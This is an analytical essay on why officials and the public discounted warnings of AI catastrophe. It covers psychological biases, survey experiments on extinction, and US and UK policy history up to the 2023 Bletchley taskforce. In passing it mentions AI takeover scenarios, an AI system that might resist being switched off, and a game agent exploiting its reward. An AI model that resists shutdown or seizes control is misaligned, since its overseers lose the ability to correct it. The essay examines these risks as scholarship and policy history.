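People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes a study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease did, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each kind of death. People on flood plains turn down heavily subsidised insurance, and they tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so by this account people will underrate every extinction threat. None of these studies was about AI, and Yudkowsky had an obvious interest in explaining why others did not share his worry.

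The lack of a precedent is real evidence against a danger that has had many chances to strike, as asteroids have, but it is hardly any evidence about a machine that nobody has built yet. People who judge danger by what they remember will find both dangers equally hard to believe in.

Yudkowsky's blog post *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) describes a related habit. People find a claim less believable the less it resembles what they already know. This usually works, since most things do not fall upwards, but it fails for a helium balloon. Yudkowsky thought it also failed for long-range forecasts, because everyday life looks so different after fifty years. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares on the "absurd" promise that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. Yudkowsky concluded that people who had called forecasts absurd would have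 done better to say "I don't know".

One of his readers objected that he had chosen strange things that came true and ignored the ones that never did, and recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half were roughly right. Another reader calculated how far a person can underestimate risk by dismissing things as absurd. If she uses "absurd" to mean a 1 per cent chance, but one in ten of the things she calls absurd come true, she will be right nine times out of ten and still have underestimated the risk tenfold. So it is reasonable to lower an estimate somewhat because a warning sounds odd, but not to stop investigating it.

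### What films may have done

Richards and colleagues open by calling the rise of a deadly superintelligence a familiar Hollywood plot. Ng talked about "killer robots" and software that turns "evil". A 2014 Guardian article by the roboticist Alan Winfield was called *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*. People plainly had fiction in mind, but there is little direct evidence of how it affected their judgement. Yudkowsky suggests in one line that films in which the world is always saved may have contaminated people's thinking, but he cites no experiment.

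It is unclear whether films would make people take a danger more or less seriously. A film makes a catastrophe easy to picture, which, by the availability heuristic, should make it seem more likely. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in 2005 that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorist attacks at the expense of emergency services that could help in any disaster. The 1998 asteroid hearing, which two films helped prompt, also suggests that politicians can take a danger seriously after seeing it in the cinema.

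Films may have had more influence on what people thought the warning was. Robot stories tend to have a villain, usually a physical machine that resents humans. Ng told his interviewer that most people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to "sentience and consciousness", and that he could not see how his software would turn evil. Even if he was right about both, the argument about badly specified goals would still hold. The agent that went round in circles collecting points in a racing game was not conscious and did not hate anyone. People who find the robot villain implausible may therefore dismiss the warning without having considered the argument about goals.

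Advocates are also tempted to tell stories. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and gave a higher figure, though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them. Similarly, a detailed story of how an AI takes over can persuade people better than the simple claim that people might lose control, even though the story is less probable. It also gives sceptics more details to dispute.

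Nordmann wrote that philosophers have always used improbable scenarios to ask what people value, and that this works because nobody has to believe the scenarios. But he objected when writers began treating a fictional scenario as real without saying so. One of his examples was a sentence that opened by moving enhancement technologies from science fiction to the laboratory and then to the marketplace.

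### The cost of sounding odd

In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, somebody reported it only 38 per cent of the time. When one person sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the figure fell to 10 per cent, even though the room became hazy. The usual explanation is that people in doubt look to see how others are reacting while trying to appear calm themselves, so everyone sees other people looking calm.

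Yudkowsky thought something similar happened with extinction. People asked him why, if the danger was real, more people were not doing something about it, and he suspected that they were judging the danger by how others reacted. A civil servant who saw no colleague working on AI catastrophe could reasonably conclude that the risk was not serious, and her colleagues could conclude the same from her inaction. Martin France described a similar pattern among Air Force officers when the subject was asteroids. But officials would have been just as quiet if each had studied the warnings and found them weak, so their silence alone does not show which explanation is right.

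Advocates knew that sounding strange hurt their cause. Later posts that link to Yudkowsky's essay on absurdity include *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*, from 2014, and a 2022 post on how the effective altruism movement, which funded much of the work on AI risk, could sound less weird if it wanted to.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Officials and voters might also neglect extinction risk because they do not see extinction as a special kind of disaster. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order. They then asked those people whether the difference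 was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead, or between 80 per cent and 100 per cent dead.

Someone counting deaths will choose the first difference, while someone who thinks mainly about the future humanity would lose will choose the second, because only survivors can rebuild. Parfit thought the second difference was greater and expected most people to disagree.

The researchers randomly gave people different versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility, so that nobody in the story died violently. A third added a reminder to think about long-term consequences. In the last, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless it died out. The table shows the percentage who thought the second difference was greater, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

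| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder about the long term | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
| Very long, very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855, and the student one 196. The last column comes from only 71 people, whom the researchers recruited through the effective altruism newsletter and similar groups. Among the public, every increase over the plain version is statistically significant except the American figure for sterility.

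People did care about extinction. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called it bad, and the average rating of how strongly they felt it needed to be prevented was 6 on a seven-point scale. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences, and that this may partly explain why governments spend so little on preventing extinction. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad.

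Many philosophers hold that people who are alive now matter most, so the majority's answer is not necessarily a mistake. Half of the British participants kept to it after they were told to consider the long term, and the most participants changed their minds when they were promised a paradise. The experiments suggest that perhaps a fifth of the public would initially side with an advocate whose argument relies on the loss of future generations. They do not show whether people thought extinction was far-fetched, because participants had to assume that the catastrophe would happen.

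Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely human extinction was, and the answers suggest that the public did not dismiss it as fantasy. In July 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, the median answer among 185 Americans was a 5 per cent chance of extinction within a hundred years. Among 143 people in China in early 2023, it was 15 per cent. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30 per cent before prevention should become society's highest priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40 per cent.

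How the question was asked made a large difference. When it mentioned no other problem, 63 per cent of the Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. In 2024, 251 Americans ranked it among eight issues, and on average it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Nordmann had objected that attention is scarce, and people did give extinction risk lower priority when they had to weigh it against other problems.

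Arguments did not change people's minds much. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This made them think harder about scale, and they then set a median threshold of 9.5 per cent for human extinction, compared with 20 per cent in the other half. But their preference between preventing extinction and spending on things like schools and hospitals hardly changed. In another experiment, people took a 10 to 15 minute course in multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. They gave extinction no higher priority afterwards, and their median estimate of its likelihood was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people who had not taken the course.

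These were fairly small online samples, and the questions covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. People may have found extinction believable but still laughed at the idea that a computer program would cause it.

### Explaining a doubt does not refute it

Yudkowsky ended his chapter by warning against its misuse. He wrote that anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error should first find the factual error it led to, and that if there is none, the psychology does not matter. One has to study astronomy to learn the odds of an asteroid strike, even if a reviewer calls a novel about one apocalyptic and naive. Likewise, an official who had grown up on robot films and disliked looking foolish could still have been right about AI.

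The same research also gives reason to doubt the judgment of people who believe the warnings. When people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer to a factual question, the answer fell outside the range 43 per cent of the time. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions of the date of a catastrophe, as well as confident estimates of "hundreds of years". Believers are also influenced by what their friends think.

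So the doubts should be judged by the reasons given for them, and AI systems of 2025 and 2026 have weakened several of those reasons. Ng's evidence no longer holds, because a single model can now translate well and write software after learning mostly from unlabelled text. The cars in Littman's argument now exist, and safety researchers no longer have to imagine the machines they are trying to make safe. AI beyond human ability now passes Nordmann's test for a legitimate subject, which is whether somebody is paying for the research, because leading companies are openly trying to build it. Researchers once studied loss of control only in theory, but they now also study it in laboratory experiments.

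Other reasons for doubting the warnings have held up better. Specialists still disagree about how and when human extinction would happen, and nobody can check an estimate of its probability. AI also still depends on people to run the mines, chip factories and power stations it needs, as Richards and colleagues said. This dependence makes it harder to see how an AI could outlive humanity soon, but it would not stop a criminal group from using one to start a pandemic.

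## Before 2023: what officials said and what agencies left undone

Officials who found warnings about AI catastrophe absurd seldom said so in print. Before 2023, the American and British governments wrote politely about the long-term risks of AI, and in 2021 the British government promised to take one of them seriously. Yet neither government had an office responsible for dealing with these risks. Interviews with sixteen people in and around government help explain why.

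### The White House view in 2016

The Obama administration set out its position in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. In a covering letter dated 12 October, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the US chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years.

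The council's technology committee discussed the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control, leaving people "extinct at worst". It noted that science fiction writers had long used this scenario and that some industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. The committee concluded that these long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

The committee's reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near future whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for research on more capable systems and how to manage them. The committee accepted that prudence required "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but did not want that concern to be the main driver of policy.

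This was a sensible argument for starting with present problems, since engineers who learn to make a self-driving car reliable may learn something about reliability in general. But if an AI system might one day resist being switched off, somebody has to work out how to keep it under control, decide which tests its developer must run, and have the legal power to see the results. A government worried only about privacy and faulty cars has much less reason to do any of this. An official who accepted the committee's argument also had no reason to ask for a new office, because under that argument existing agencies could do everything needed.

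The committee took the same approach to regulation. If a company put AI into a product that an agency already regulated, officials were to ask first whether the existing rules were good enough. The main examples were self-driving cars and drones, which the Transportation Department regulates. This approach works for AI in a vehicle, but a general-purpose system that people cannot control has no obvious regulator.

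Holdren and Smith's forecast was more confident than the evidence in the report justified. The committee cited a survey of AI researchers in which half thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, four years after the 20-year period ended. It rightly called such predictions highly uncertain. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. A review of old technology forecasts had found that those made more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. This poor record is as much a reason to doubt Holdren and Smith's "very unlikely" as to doubt the researchers' estimate of 2040.

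The committee also asked researchers how the government could tell that human-level AI was approaching. Some suggested watching for a machine that could handle broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others suggested looking for a single method that replaced several specialised ones. The most common technical answer was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian, both of which anyone could ask ChatGPT to do by the end of 2022.

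The committee recommended that an interagency group watch for these milestones and report to senior officials. The Commerce Department and the White House science office co-chaired the group, and its members included the Defense Department, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. So the agencies that would later compete over AI were already in the same group in 2016, with instructions to monitor progress and share what they learned, but the administration that gave those instructions left office three months later.

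President Obama discussed the subject in an interview that *Wired* published on the day of the covering letter. Inverse reported that he thought popular culture had influenced people's ideas about AI. He distinguished the general AI of science fiction, which he thought was still a fairly long way off, from the specialised AI already in everyday use. According to ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, he thought general AI was worth considering because it "stretches our imaginations" and raises questions about choice and free will. The dangers he wanted to deal with were lost jobs, lower wages and inequality. He was using superintelligence as a thought experiment, which is how Nordmann thought people should use improbable scenarios.

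Reporters passed on the government's reassurance, which Mlot (2016), in *White House*, summed up as "don't worry about killer robots". But the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the administration had made weak recommendations about openness because it underestimated AI's effects. He wanted the public to have democratic control over how AI developed.

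### What sixteen policymakers said in private

Three years later, two researchers at the University of Warwick began interviewing policymakers in confidence about catastrophic risk. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports their interviews with sixteen people from late 2019 through 2020. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission. Others worked for companies or campaigning and research groups. All dealt with policy on AI or biotechnology, though not all worked directly on catastrophic threats.

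The interviews lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams asked what dangers technology might bring over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were dealing with them, and what stood in the way. They labelled recurring ideas in the transcripts and grouped them into four themes, which they called scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

People in different institutions and fields were sceptical of governments, not of the dangers, and thought existing arrangements inadequate. One person who wrote AI policy was unsure what the response to a big international crisis involving AI would be. Several thought that governments would act only after a disaster. In late 2019, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic began, a senior government adviser feared that the world would prepare for a pandemic only when it was too late, just as the United States had taken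 terrorism seriously only after the attacks of September 2001.

Nathan and Hyams used "realism" as a category for remarks about why governments neglect such dangers. States compete with one another, and politicians put their own citizens first. International civil servants respond to the mandates that member states give them, to the news, and to rival agencies that might win a bigger budget. An interviewee who had moved from government research to a campaigning organisation compared legislators to single parents with three jobs, who only have time to think about the next thing. People who were busy with specific problems also distrusted grand designs. A leading AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation "in very general terms".

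Interviewees were more hopeful about the theme of influence. They thought individuals could change policy, especially before politicians had taken sides. The last theme was work outside government, where some saw the best chance of progress. They mentioned codes of conduct, research funders, banks and insurers, and better incentives for scientists. The head of one non-governmental organisation said that profit and academic tenure gave researchers little reason to work on subjects such as biosafety policy.

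Nathan and Hyams traced the obstacles their interviewees described to institutions and competition between states, not to individuals. Hardly anyone blamed the prejudices of individual officials. Nathan and Hyams concluded that catastrophic risk often "falls between the cracks", almost by accident, because officials have too little time and attention. They also pointed to climate change, where senior officials have long accepted the science but still do not act decisively. Convincing an official that a danger is real may therefore change very little.

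### The trouble with the words

Interviewees brought up ridicule when they talked about language. One said that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders, and that officials who worked on reducing risks would think it "too far out". This person suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. The tail of a probability distribution contains rare, extreme outcomes, which professional risk managers already plan for. An official could use the new phrase in a memo to describe the same danger without embarrassment.

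Another interviewee, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped the older phrase would become respectable. This person wanted to be able to describe such work to a four-star general within three to five years without being taken for "a doomsday prepper", someone who stockpiles food and weapons for the collapse of society.

Unfamiliar terms could cause trouble even when nobody ridiculed the risk. One expert on health security said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury wants to know what the word means and what return the money will bring, but there is no standard definition for budgeting. An official may fail to get funding because the two departments use words differently, even if both believe the danger is real.

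One interviewee who tried to influence legislators described working with a senior aide to a member of Congress. The aide had become convinced that one aspect of global catastrophic risk deserved more attention, though the member neither cared about the subject nor understood it. The interviewee helped the aide make a small change to the wording of a directive, and as a result a significant amount of money was to go to ethics research on that aspect of the risk. The issue got money without changing the legislator's mind or attracting public attention, through the kind of quiet decision among specialists that Baumgartner and Jones describe. But money won this way depends heavily on a few people, who may soon change jobs.

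These findings fit the idea that sounding odd kept AI catastrophe off official agendas, but they are weak evidence for it. The remark about scared leaders came from someone who had tried to alert decision-makers to the dangers of human-level AI, so it is an advocate's account of how other people reacted. Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts and asked them to suggest others, which gave them access to senior people but probably favoured those who already took the subject seriously. The interviews covered biotechnology as well as AI, and a pandemic started partway through. Nathan and Hyams write that sixteen interviews cannot support general claims about policymakers. Nobody checked the story about the directive, and the published version does not name the member, the sum or the technology.

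Nathan and Hyams saw a drawback in bland language. It may help an official win colleagues' approval for a small programme, but probably only pressure from voters or political leaders can overcome the hardest obstacles, such as military competition and short electoral cycles. Alarming language might be better at creating that pressure, because it makes people aware of the dangers.

### Britain takes the risk "seriously"

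In September 2021, the UK government wrote in its *National AI Strategy* that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the "unforeseeable changes" this would bring. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do the full range of mental work that people do, and non-aligned means that its goals conflict with what people want. Five years earlier, the White House had told officials to let such concerns have little effect on policy.

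The next paragraph of the strategy moved to risks "here and now", such as deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian states, and attacks on infrastructure. For the longer term, the government promised that the Office for AI, the small unit that published the strategy, would coordinate work across government to assess risks accurately, which would include checking whether the government had enough technical expertise. It also promised that officials would monitor progress in AI more closely, and that central government would work with the security services to consider both narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue".

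These promises became the last two of ten actions on governing AI. Action 9 was to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks, and Action 10 was to work with national security officials, defence officials and leading researchers to "understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Neither had a deadline or a budget, whereas the first action, a paper on regulation that would encourage innovation, was due in early 2022. The Office for AI could coordinate an assessment, but the strategy gave it no power over AI developers.

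Still, in the strategy, the British government described loss of control as a real risk and connected it with national security before ChatGPT and without a public scandal. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the policy image had started to change before any venue had real authority over the issue. NASA had been in a similar position with asteroids after 2005, except that a law set out its duty, with a numerical target and a deadline.

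### What a two-year window hides

An official who takes a distant danger seriously may still have nowhere to record it. Many governments keep a national risk register, which lists possible emergencies and estimates how likely and how harmful each would be. Departments use it to decide what to prepare for. Nathan and Hyams note that supporters think registers help senior officials cooperate and compare risks objectively, though some scholars dispute this. Whether a register includes distant dangers depends largely on how many years ahead it covers.

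Suppose experts think there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, but the register covers only the next two. The chance of getting through all ten years safely is 90 per cent. If the danger is the same every year, the chance of getting through any two years is the fifth root of 0.9, or about 97.9 per cent, so the register will show a risk of about 2 per cent.

But the danger from AI is unlikely to be the same every year if the systems keep getting more capable. Suppose it doubles each year and the total over ten years is still 10 per cent. Almost all the risk then comes near the end. The table shows what officials would record if they updated the register every two years and nothing had yet gone wrong.

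| Period | Chance if the danger is constant, % | Chance if the danger doubles each year, % |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Years 3 and 4 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Years 5 and 6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Years 7 and 8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Years 9 and 10 | 2.1 | 7.6 |

In the first period the register would show a risk of about 1 in 3,200, so officials would probably leave it out. If the catastrophe could not happen before year nine, they would correctly enter zero four times in a row. Everyone could accept the experts' estimate and still fill in the register honestly.

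This does little harm if the government can prepare quickly. A council that expects a flood next winter can buy sandbags in the autumn. But if safeguards against AI catastrophe take six years to develop, work must begin by the start of year three to be ready for years nine and ten. At that point the register shows a risk of 0.1 per cent, and it doesn't show 7.6 per cent until only two years remain.

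Short windows make sense because long-range forecasts are often worthless. The forecasts the White House committee reviewed in 2016 became unreliable after about ten years. Officials could address both problems by keeping the short window for emergency supplies and separately listing dangers that might grow much greater and would take years to prepare for.

### Who did the work instead

Since agencies had no reason to treat AI catastrophe as their own problem, most of the early work took place elsewhere. Philanthropists, many of them connected with effective altruism, paid for much of it, and universities housed some of the researchers. *12 Risks with infinite impact*, an early example from 2015, surveyed global dangers, including AI. Dennis Pamlin of the Global Challenges Foundation, a private body, wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University.

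The White House committee relied on outsiders to forecast AI. The projects it listed in 2016 were a panel of the main American association of AI researchers, a conference held by the charity Future of Life Institute, and a Stanford University study planned to last a hundred years. But the committee also cited an American intelligence programme that searched patents and scientific papers for signs of important new technologies, so at least one part of government was paying for forecasts of technology in general.

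The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council. Most of it came from the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the Office of Naval Research, and two agencies that fund ambitious research for the military and the intelligence services. Some of those agencies could fund work on making AI reliable, but research agencies award grants and cannot tell a company to change what it is building. The administration also wanted mainly to see more AI. Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, said in July 2016 that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

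Private work reached officials, sometimes years later. In 2022, a Senate committee cited a report from the Global Challenges Foundation as its source for the claim that AI could pose a catastrophic risk.

### Congress asks for an assessment

That citation appears in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), a report on a bill that Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had introduced in June. They wanted the government to assess every kind of danger that could destroy or badly set back civilisation, and to plan for the survival of the population. The committee approved the bill in August by voice vote.

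The committee's press release *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* lists "AI systems gone awry" among the events for which the government was unprepared, together with new diseases, biotechnology accidents, supervolcanoes and solar flares. The list presented AI as an emergency to prepare for, alongside dangers not generally seen as science fiction. Portman said Covid-19 had shown that there were "deadly risks over the horizon". He called them "low probability yet high impact risks", which is close to the language of tail risk.

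Congress added a revised version to the annual defence law, and it took effect on 23 December 2022. The text is in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security) and defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its list of example threats includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies", but does not name AI.

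The Act addressed the problem of short windows by requiring expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over 30 years. At the constant rate in the example above, a danger listed at 2 per cent in a two-year register has a 27 per cent chance of occurring within 30 years. The Act also required a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall over ten years, and a list of threats that included even very unlikely ones. The first report was due within a year, but later ones were due only every ten years, although AI changes every few months.

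The Act was much weaker as an instruction to agencies. The Senate bill would have had the president create a committee of senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence. The final text drops the committee and gives the task to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who must coordinate with a long list of other officials. That list omits the intelligence director but includes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so within about three years of the interviews a four-star general had a legal reason to hear about global catastrophic and existential risk. But the Act gives the Secretary no new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports, according to the U.S. Code, and it provides no money.

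### The answer that came back

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the work to a research centre that the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, runs for the department. RAND announced the result in the newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* on 31 October 2024, ten months after Congress's deadline for the first report.

In that assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compared six dangers. They used geological records to estimate that a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years, and that an asteroid about three kilometres across, large enough to devastate the world, hits the Earth about once in 10 million years. The estimates they found for nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 per cent. Their summary gave no figure for AI. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply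 uncertain" because it depends on what people decide to do, and they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. One section is headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", although Congress had asked for estimates of likelihood.

Willis and colleagues thought AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, disrupt governments and economies, and perhaps leave people without control over their own future. They listed possible ways to prevent these outcomes, including keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, keeping the ability to withdraw a system that causes harm, and pausing AI development until safety measures are in place.

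They had much less to offer FEMA. It had become responsible for assessing AI risk, but its job is to help people during and after disasters, and its usual tools could do little about AI. For every other danger they listed ways to respond and recover, such as evacuating people from around a supervolcano or stockpiling food for a nuclear war. For AI they wrote that this was "not applicable", because nobody knew what form the catastrophe would take. They also warned that the harm might build up slowly as people came to depend on AI in essential systems, whereas emergency agencies plan for disasters that happen at a particular time and place.

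Willis and colleagues recommended that governments plan for catastrophic risks once there is adequate evidence, and pay for research to reduce uncertainty about them. Without that research, an agency could follow the first recommendation and still make no plans for AI, because it could wait for evidence that nobody had the money to collect. They also advised governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove.

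Some specialists have since given numbers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks for 2025 to 2030 and gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. These are opinions, not measurements, but even a two-year register would have to include a danger of that size. By the time RAND published its assessment, the American government had already opened an office in the Commerce Department, not FEMA, to test advanced AI.

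## 2023 to 2025: safety institutes are founded, then renamed for security

An exchange about AI risk drew laughter in the White House press room on 30 March 2023. The Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and more than a thousand others, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had already addressed several of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Doocy then quoted an expert who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

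The expert Doocy cited was Yudkowsky. According to the official White House transcript, the reporters and Jean-Pierre laughed, and she remarked on Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre said five times during the exchange that there was a comprehensive process, and she ended by thanking him for the drama.

Some of the laughter was probably at Doocy's manner, so it is poor evidence of what anyone in the room thought about extinction. The only policy Jean-Pierre could point to in her answers was the Blueprint. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* lists the Blueprint's five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination, privacy, explanations, and a human alternative. Officials had written them mainly for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. When Fox asked again afterwards, Jean-Pierre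 referred the question to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security and foreign policy. The council had still not commented more than a day later.

Five weeks after the briefing, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks* (Boak, 2023) described the administration's aim as protecting people's rights and safety. The White House list of participants includes the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the president's economic and domestic policy advisers.

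### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes as the world's two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta signed. Roll Call's *Experts say AI poses ‘extinction’ level of risk* counted more than 350 signatories.

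The organisers wanted to make concerns about AI less embarrassing to raise. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that they hoped to overcome this. In the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in politics without seeming extreme. They did not ask for a law, agency or pause, which made the statement easier to sign but gave officials no specific action to take.

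The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, reposted the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it, as STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports. Six days earlier, he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss risks including existential threats, according to the joint text in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). When an interviewer asked him in June whether he believed in such a risk, he talked first about jobs and misuse, and then about dangers "that some would call existential", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

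American officials were more guarded. Jean-Pierre would not say whether President Biden thought AI could lead to extinction, but said his administration took reducing the risks seriously, according to *AI will kill us all* (2023), a news item reposted on a blog. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had met more than 100 executives and experts with his staff but had no bill. A Commerce Department agency was collecting comments on how to audit AI systems, and two former Federal Trade Commission officials wanted the commission to use its existing consumer and competition powers. These efforts were under way before the statement appeared, so it is hard to credit the statement with any particular American decision.

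### A start-up inside a British ministry

Britain already had money to spend on AI, which ministers had first announced in April 2023 for a taskforce that would give the country its own capability in general-purpose AI models and get businesses and public services to use them. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was to go into infrastructure and public procurement. Ministers also promised that the taskforce would prioritise safety, partly because people would not adopt AI they did not trust.

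In June Sunak appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who two months earlier had published a *Financial Times* article titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". By September Hogarth was describing the taskforce's mission as building a research team to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. When the taskforce became a permanent institute in November, it kept the safety research, while the ministry kept the work on public services and national capability. Like asteroid searches, the safety research had received some of its funding from people with other goals.

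The government chose a start-up unit partly because it had already decided, in a plan published in March 2023, to leave AI to existing regulators and create no new one. The unit also needed no legislation, because it tested models with the companies' permission. It did not have to be a separate legal entity because it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose top civil servant answered for its spending. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines and gave it similar freedom to act, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the department's secretary of state.

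The department also had almost nobody who could do the work. When Hogarth arrived, just one of its roughly 1,500 civil servants was a researcher on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the time. That researcher had three years' experience and had interrupted his doctorate to join. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience. The total was over 50 by September, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), and 150 by the end of October, as Hogarth (2023) reported. A large junior team could score as well as a small expert one on this measure, but the starting figure of three years shows how little the government had in place to follow up its 2021 promise to take loss of control seriously. Hogarth found that his hardest task was persuading researchers to leave companies that paid far more.

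Security officials were involved from the beginning. The first advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and a deputy national security adviser, as well as Bengio and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

### Bletchley

Sunak explained his reasons in a speech to the Royal Society on 26 October 2023 (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said AI might help people build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted the extinction statement, then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious and the developers themselves were giving the warning. He said companies should not be "marking their own homework"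 and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

Sunak was using Roache's argument about speculative ethics, that a small chance of a very large loss can justify some preparation. City AM's *No10* reported that the Government Office for Science had advised that an existential threat from future AI was "highly unlikely", but that there was not enough evidence to rule it out. A £100 million testing team is easier to defend with this argument than heavy regulation would have been, and Sunak said he would not rush to regulate.

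People still made fun of him. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested the nickname "Dr Doom". But by then the team had money, researchers and access to the companies' models, so ridicule could no longer keep it from starting work.

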